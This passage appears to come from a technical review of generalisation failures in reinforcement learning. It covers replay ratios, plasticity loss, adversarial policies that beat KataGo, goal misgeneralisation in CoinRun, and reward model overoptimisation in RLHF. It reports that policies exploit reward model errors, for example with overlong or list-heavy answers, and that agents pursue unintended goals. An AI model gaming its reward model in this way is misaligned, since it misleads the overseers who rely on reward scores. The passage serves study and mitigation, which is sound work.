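Divergence does not explain every failure. Li and colleagues also normalised features, but high replay ratios were still harmful. On the fish task, the estimates for the policy's actions were no more inflated, relative to those for recorded actions, at high ratios than at low ones.

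In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for a rising held-out error, that the main cause is poor targets produced by small networks. Larger minibatches lowered the training error at every network size they tested, but could raise the held-out error in small networks. Larger networks had lower errors on both training and held-out steps, whereas in ordinary overfitting a larger network can memorise more. Fu and colleagues also trained separate networks to copy the targets, and even large ones had high held-out errors when a small network had produced the targets. A larger network may therefore help where a supervised learning practitioner would try a smaller one.

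### Losing the ability to learn

Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Unlike an overfitted network, which can still learn new examples, a network that has lost plasticity struggles to reduce its error even on the new examples it trains on. *AltNet* (2025) notes that some researchers also use "plasticity" to mean how well a network generalises to unseen data.

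Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity by giving the network a new task. They add random offsets to its current outputs, train it towards these new targets for a fixed number of updates, and calculate the share of the error it removes:

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

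A network that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8, while one that only reduces it to 0.45 has a plasticity of 0.1. A developer can run this test on a copy of the network, so the agent's own training is unaffected.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three simulated movement tasks with random noise added to the agent's observations. On the four-legged running task, most runs that did no better than random play had lost nearly all their plasticity. On walker-run, an easier running task, noise left the networks more plastic on average, and the more plastic networks scored slightly worse. Low plasticity is therefore a warning sign but doesn't always mean training has failed.

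Several changes inside a network can accompany the loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists neurons that stop responding, weights that grow and internal features that become redundant, and notes that they do not always occur together. *AltNet* describes the precise cause as unknown.

| What the developer finds | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Training TD error falls while held-out TD error rises | The value network fits its stored steps or poor targets too closely |
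| Estimates exceed the highest possible return | Values have diverged |
| A copy of the network can barely learn new random targets | Plasticity loss |
| A new network also fails to learn from the same buffer | The buffer may lack the experience needed |

### When the agent cannot collect anything new

Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case of reuse. The agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as a log of another controller's decisions, and never acts during training. Every further update raises the replay ratio, and the agent cannot try an action it overrates and correct its estimate. The passive Atari agents described earlier failed for this reason.

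Pessimism matters more for offline agents. Suppose two value networks estimate the value of a common action in the dataset at 4.9 and 5.1, and that of an unseen action at 2 and 10. The averages are 5 and 6, so an ordinary agent picks the unseen action. A pessimistic agent with β = 1 scores them 4.9 and 2, and picks the common one. If the unseen action is worth 8, the pessimistic agent misses a better choice. An online agent could try the unseen action and learn its value, but an offline agent has to weigh the possible gain against the risk of an error it can't correct.

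Another approach keeps the policy close to the actions in the dataset. Hussing and colleagues borrowed their penalty on unfamiliar actions from offline methods. They warn that using it throughout online training would hamper exploration. This drawback doesn't apply offline, because the agent cannot explore.

Held-out steps from the dataset usually don't include the actions the policy would choose, so the developer needs new episodes, from a reliable simulator or a cautious trial, to learn how the policy performs.

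### What helps

Collecting more experience addresses the cause most directly. Fedus and colleagues varied the replay ratio of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 14 Atari games, keeping the total number of updates and the buffer size fixed. Updating once every 40 steps instead of every 4 raised the median score by 16.9 per cent, while updating 2.5 times per step lowered it by 56.8 per cent. The agents that updated less often also played far more, so the comparison shows the value of extra experience rather than the harm of reuse alone.

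Varied experience also helps generalisation. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained DQN on 40 starting positions in a small navigation task and kept every step in the replay buffer. Agents that explored for longer did better from new starting positions, while their return on the training positions hardly changed.

When new steps are hard to collect, as on a real robot, developers can combine a higher replay ratio with resets or regularisation. Nauman and colleagues compared 64 combinations of methods on 14 tasks, with 2 and 16 updates per step. With 16 updates, resets helped most reliably. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, worked well on the DeepMind Control Suite but poorly on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can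 amplify its input, worked better on MetaWorld.

Pessimistic methods often reduced performance when the agent already used one of these remedies. Layer normalisation even reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. We therefore cannot infer which fault a remedy corrected from its success.

Resets also have drawbacks. Performance drops sharply after each one, which may be unacceptable on a machine in use. *AltNet* describes a method that keeps several networks and resets one at a time, so the others can guide the agent while the reset network learns. Resets also need useful data in the buffer. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets did no better than random play, while their feature rescaling allowed it to learn.

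Li and colleagues used held-out TD error to choose between forms of regularisation. They trained five agents on the same buffer, each with different regularisation, and usually let the agent with the lowest held-out error act. Over 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 out of seven, compared with 3.60 for the best single form of regularisation. It needs more computation because all five agents train at once.

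By 2026, high replay ratios were common in research but still needed safeguards. *R2R2* (2026) says standard methods are usually limited to one update per step, while the recent trend is about 20. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports ratios of up to 32 using Hussing and colleagues' feature rescaling. But *FIRE* (2026) reports that SimBa, a recent network design for SAC, had not scaled past one update per step without resets. The paper proposes a gentler way to reinitialise networks, which matched or beat full resets in its tests. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) applies resets to language models, where repeated passes over a fixed problem set raise similar concerns.

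Researchers have not found a combination that works everywhere. Nauman and colleagues got excellent results on the DeepMind Control Suite by combining resets with layer normalisation. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested agents with noisy observations and found that resets alone did better than this combination at every noise level they tried. A developer can start with one update per step and keep a higher ratio only if the agent earns a higher return from the same number of new steps.

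## When opponents or conditions differ from training

Even with an exact score, many levels and plenty of new experience, an agent learns only about situations that arise in its training. A developer should therefore ask what the agent will meet in use that was missing from training, such as an opponent with an unusual strategy or a game with one feature changed. More training episodes won't reveal these differences, because the opponents and settings stay the same.

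### Why self-play leaves gaps

In self-play, the agent sees only positions that it and its copies reach. If no copy ever tries a plan, the agent never practices answering it. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so a program has to judge nearly all of them by their similarity to the few it has seen.

The results of self-play games do not reveal these gaps. An agent that plays an exact copy of itself, taking each colour equally often, averages a result of zero however well or badly it plays. A more informative measure is exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent μ could gain against the agent's policy π:

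$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}[z(\mu,\pi)] - v^*$$

Here *z* is the opponent's result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v*\* is the result of perfect play by both sides, which is 0 if they swap colours. Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, but any opponent that beats the agent sets a lower limit on it. If an opponent wins 72 per cent of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.72 − 0.28, or 0.44.

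Training only against the latest version can also make an agent cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns to play paper, and version 3 learns to play scissors, which loses to version 1. If version 3 instead trains equally against both earlier versions, scissors averages 0, with one win and one loss. Paper averages +0.5 because it beats rock and draws with paper, so version 3 keeps playing paper.

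Silver and colleagues used such a pool to train AlphaGo's policy network. In each batch of games, the network played a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, to prevent "overfitting to the current policy". They added the current network to the pool every 500 updates, or about 20 times over the 10,000 updates of training. They report no results for a run without the pool, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A pool helps an agent keep the ability to beat its earlier versions, but gives it no practice against strategies that none of them played.

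### How an adversary learned to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such strategies by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen KataGo network, the victim. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so it did not learn to imitate the victim. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and the victim's network to predict the replies. This required querying the victim's network but not seeing its weights.

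The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first trained against an early version. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

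The researchers repeated the attack on the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

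Search is measured in visits, which count the positions the program examines before each move. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness, probably because the search relies on the same network to judge positions. The last two rows have larger standard errors, about 5 and 6 percentage points.

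The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being the stronger player. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On an online Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. He also beat Leela Zero, another Go program trained by self-play, so the weakness was not confined to KataGo.

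### Each defence failed against a new attack

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. This result puts the adversary's true win rate below about 6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

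That limit applies only to the adversary in the test. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the strengthened networks, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. The table gives results for new or further-trained adversaries.

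| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the December ring attack to its training. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to an attack that used a ring with a different shape.

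The nine-round defence shows how much a test's result depends on the attacker. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the defended program at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The adversary in the table won 42 per cent when the program used sixteen times as much search. A tester who had tried only the new adversary might have concluded that a moderate amount of search made the program safe.

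Since the vision transformer also failed, convolutional networks cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that meets only opponents like itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it, since all the programs they attacked had learned mainly by self-play. They suggest training with a more varied population of opponents, or finding attacks with less computation so that a program can train against many more of them. In their nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

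The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. A developer who relies on a later version needs to train a new adversary against it, because a new adversary could find weaknesses even if an old one fails.

### Agents that run past the coin

A change of conditions can cause failures even when no opponent is looking for weaknesses. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels of CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin.

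In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what the reward measured. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Both produce a low return, so a tester should count them separately.

An agent may also collect the coin often without looking for it. In a later experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

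With the coin always at the end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same return, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer the first. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin touches it by accident in 55 per cent of those levels and always in the rest. With 10 points per coin, its average return is

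$$10 \times (1 - 0.02 \times 0.45) = 9.91$$

compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. This difference would hardly show on a training curve, but training can still act on it.

The amount of variation needed in training differs between tasks. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level learned to find them anywhere in it. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the area where it could appear was quite large.

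Sometimes the training levels don't determine what the right behaviour is. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This was a mistake if the goal was to reach lines, but not if the goal was to reach yellow objects, and the training rewards would have been the same for either goal.

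In CoinRun, the agent's value network predicted high returns near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, so a developer cannot rely on a drop in predicted return to detect this fault.

### Atari agents in easier games

Agents fail in similar ways on the altered Atari games described earlier. The table gives scores from Blüml and colleagues for three training methods. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results. Here, IMPALA is a training method from the same work as the IMPALA network in the earlier CoinRun experiments.

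| Game and change | PPO | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player recoloured red | 99 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong, opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 13,525 → 0 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
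| StarGunner, flying enemies stay still | 29,288 → 4,244 | 59,269 → 235,031 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The Boxing result is the clearest evidence that the agent relied on a superficial feature, because only a colour changed. Kangaroo is harder to interpret because removing the monkeys also removes the points earned by punching them. But the PPO agent scored nothing, even though the player can still earn points by collecting fruit and reaching the baby kangaroo.

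The agents sometimes coped with the changes. IMPALA handled the stopped cars, and both IMPALA and DQN scored far more against the stationary enemies in StarGunner. But IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, which supports the claim that most of the changes made the games easier. The exceptions were Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chased the player, and Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The comparison somewhat favours people over the agents, because only people could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game.

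Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops in performance. Changing the input can therefore remove one shortcut without removing others.

### Is this overfitting?

Blüml and colleagues say their agents "often completely overfit to their training tasks". If that is right, the agents learned accidental features of a narrow set of conditions, and the remedy would be to train on more varied conditions and hold out some variations for testing. The Freeway agents described earlier support this explanation, since their scores on other versions of the game rose and then fell.

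Langosco and colleagues instead treat the CoinRun failure as a problem of distribution shift, a difference between training and test conditions. On this reading, no number of held-out levels with the coin in its usual place would reveal the failure. The tester has to identify what stayed constant in training and change it.

A developer can often decide between the readings by adding more training levels of the same kind. In the ordinary CoinRun experiments, this almost eliminated the gap between training and held-out levels, so those agents had overfitted. When the coin was always at the end of the level, agents did not learn to seek it even with 100,000 levels, but moving the coin in a few levels made a large difference. This failure therefore fits the second reading better and would not count as a generalisation gap as defined here.

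KataGo is a harder case because the rules, board and reward were the same in training and in the attack. Someone who wants a program that beats every opponent can fairly call the ring a failure at the task KataGo trained on. But the distribution of positions had changed, and Wang and colleagues found that KataGo predicted the winner much less accurately through most of the games it lost to the adversary than in self-play. A held-out set of self-play games would probably not have revealed the weakness, so testing for it still requires a different opponent.

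A developer should list the features that never varied in training, such as colours, positions, speeds and opponents, and test the agent with one changed at a time, so that the cause of a failure is easier to find. If the agent will meet a change in use, the developer can add examples of it to training, but should keep other variations for the final test. KataGo learned to resist the attacks in its training data but still lost to new ones, so success on a familiar variation is weak evidence of success on an unfamiliar one.

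If an agent will face hostile opponents, its developer should train an adversary against the exact version that people will use. The developer should report how much computation the adversary had, how much search the agent used and how many games they played. If the adversary fails, this shows only that this attack found no weakness within that budget.

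## When the reward is a learned model

Sometimes the reward is itself a prediction, as when a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. If the reward model learned from people's judgements, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is an ordinary supervised model trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, so it brings back the risk of overfitting that an exact score avoids. The policy can earn reward from the reward model's mistakes.

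### How people's choices become a score

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to converse with a language model and, at each step, choose the more helpful of two replies. A reward model learns from such choices to assign a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to each answer *y* to a prompt *x*. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number.

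The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give an answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives it 73 per cent and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Training minimises the average of −log *P*(chosen ≻ rejected), which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 and the rejected answer 2, it gives the person's choice a probability of 27 per cent, and the loss is 1.31. The update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.31.

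When a reward model scores answers to the same prompt, only the differences between the scores matter. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another.

The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree on 60 to 75 per cent of pairs. The paper's reward models predicted 60 to 75 per cent of held-out labels correctly.

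### Why training favours overrated answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in which a small proxy reward model picked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a much larger gold model scored them in place of human judges.

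| Answers sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten answers were enough to include the right one, but a hundred included one that the proxy badly overrated, and that answer was selected because it had the highest score. Results for single questions don't follow the average trend closely, as the recovery at 30,000 answers shows. The gold model also scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so its scores are imperfect too.

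The cause is the same as when an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. An answer with proxy score *s* then has an expected true reward of

$$s \times \frac{\text{Var(true reward)}}{\text{Var(true reward)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 have an average true reward of 1. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so this kind of error alone would never make the true reward fall.

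The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers that people judged. Suppose the longer answer in each training pair was usually better, but no answer was over 300 words. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy may then write 2,000 words where 50 would do. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and expect it caused most of the decline in their experiments.

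### The rise and fall of the true reward

To measure that decline, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

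They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting model π<sub>0</sub>:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. If every answer the policy gives is 7.4 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the divergence is log 7.4, or 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-*n* sampling, they used the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 nats for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

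With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger *b* means the proxy's errors outweigh the gains sooner. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so the formulas describe the data but don't follow from a theory. The second formula cannot hold very near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

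Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* sampling,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

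With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, also invented, the peak is at *d* = e<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5.

| Distance *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 1.52 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 9.0 | 80 | 1.10 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15.0 | 225 | −1.25 |

Under this formula, stopping too early loses less of the possible gain than stopping too late. Whatever the values of *a* and *b*, the policy has 85 per cent of the best possible gain at half the peak distance and 61 per cent at twice the peak distance. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, the gain is zero.

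A safe KL divergence for one method can't be inferred from that of another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach the same gold reward. The two methods looked much more similar when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Larger proxies delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly depended on the proxy's size, while *b* fell steadily as the proxy grew. In the invented example, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raise the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

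Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold reward, though less regularly than enlarging the proxy did. Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

### Testing with a second reward model

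Most developers have no gold model, but they can split their comparisons in half and train a reward model on each half. Bai and colleagues did this, then trained a policy against one (the training reward model) and scored the same answers with the other (the test reward model). The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores than the test reward model. Larger reward models were less prone to this divergence.

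With *P*<sub>A</sub> for the average score from the training reward model, *P*<sub>B</sub> for the score from the test reward model and *T* for the true reward, all on a common scale, the reward gap splits into two parts:

$$P_A - T = (P_A - P_B) + (P_B - T)$$

The difference *P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub> reflects what one reward model learned from chance features of its half of the data. Errors that both models make cancel out of this difference but remain in *P*<sub>B</sub> − *T*. A growing difference is a good warning, but agreement between the models doesn't prove that the answers are good. Bai and colleagues also caution that their two reward models may fail together.

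Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. On summarising Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked a different answer best out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored each other's top answers higher than reward models from other runs did. Bai and colleagues built both of their reward models on the same pretraining data, so their test probably understated the problem.

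Human comparisons are a stronger test. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved during training, and found that the reward model had predicted much larger improvements than the workers' choices showed. Part of the gap arose because the policy wrote one reply at the end of an existing conversation in training, while the workers held whole conversations with it. When the reward model scored those whole conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to the workers' choices.

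### How much optimisation the preference data support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*.

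They derive this from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *m* such draws lies about σ√(2 log *m*) above the average. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and only a fraction *p* of those are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so the data cannot support a larger gain than picking the best of about 2*pM* answers. The limit on KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way, which gives

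$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The data limit therefore rises slowly as the number of comparisons grows. With *p* = 1, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37 per cent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The KL budget should then grow in line with log(*pM*). Each doubling of the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats more, which in best-of-*n* sampling means choosing among about twice as many answers. Nobody knows *p* for a real task, so the rule gives the growth of the budget but not its starting value. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the gain, and does not predict how far the true reward falls if a developer exceeds the budget.

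Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward and log *M* itself explained 99.0 per cent, too close to distinguish the two formulas. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to *M* fitted far worse, explaining 57 per cent of the variation.

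Every prompt in these experiments had 300 comparisons, so larger data sets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the gains may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL divergence very differently, so their budget in nats may not carry over.

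### Two explanations and what they predict

Researchers disagree about why the true reward falls. Lambert's view, described earlier, is that the measure was wrong from the start. The other explanation is that the reward model learned a reasonable measure from its labelled pairs, but gave inaccurate scores to the new kinds of answers that the policy went on to produce. On this view, the reward gap in the policy comes from the reward model's failure to generalise.

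Lambert calls it an open question which training errors cause over-optimisation, and lists overfitting of the reward model as one possible cause. The two explanations lead to different remedies.

| Remedy | If the labels reward the wrong thing | If the reward model misjudges new answers |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Several reward models | Little help, because all learn from the same labels | Helps where they disagree |
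| More comparisons or a larger reward model | Little help | Helps |
| Fresh labels on the policy's current answers | Little help if the same people judge in the same way | Helps most |
| Better judgements, from experts or with more time | Helps most | Little help |

### KL penalties

Most RLHF training subtracts a penalty from the reward equal to λ times the KL divergence. Both Bai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to *d* for much of training. If it rises as *cd*, the penalised reward is *cd* − λ*d*<sup>2</sup>, which peaks at *d* = *c*/(2λ). Doubling λ halves the distance at which training settles. In the invented example with a peak at 4.5, if *c* were 1, a λ of about 0.11 would stop the policy at the peak.

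The penalty sets a stopping point without making the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence.

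A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also prevent much of the improvement. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and this penalty significantly reduced performance. A penalty should limit the damage under either explanation, so these results don't favour one over the other.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and give a second answer scores of 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The second answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, because one model overrates it. Taking the lowest score instead ranks the first answer higher, 0.9 against 0.5. Subtracting half the variance from the average also ranks the first answer higher, 1.0 against 0.2.

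Coste and colleagues tested both cautious rules with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-*n* sampling, they found no over-optimisation with either rule. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced it, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model, prevented it without a notable loss of performance.

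Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found a smaller benefit. When a single reward model chose among the Reddit summaries in best-of-*n* sampling, a separate evaluation model rated the chosen summary above the starting model's in 85.3 per cent of cases. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and an ensemble from five runs to 90 per cent. Ensembles from different pretraining runs also led to the fewest declines in reinforcement learning, but did not eliminate them.

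In an ensemble of reward models, the variety of the models matters more than their number. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports that one network with three output layers matched three separate reward models while using fewer computing resources.

In that 2024 paper, PPO against a single reward model again made the gold reward rise and then fall. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of reward-model ensembles in which giving each member its own small set of added weights worked better than giving it only its own output layer.

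As with value networks, an ensemble cannot correct an error that every member makes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ensemble of reward models, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labellers had shown no preference for them. The reward models had all made the same error on answers unlike those in their data. An ensemble's failure is therefore not evidence that the labels were wrong.

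The summaries are a less clear case. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and training against the ensemble doubled their length. The reward models had learned a real preference but applied it far beyond the lengths people had judged.

### More data and fresh labels

Using more comparisons and using larger reward models both raised the gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, which supports the generalisation explanation. Coste and colleagues found that using an ensemble of reward models added a further gain in each case. However, the gold model's labels in these experiments were correct by definition. If the labels reward the wrong behaviour, a better reward model only predicts those labels more accurately.

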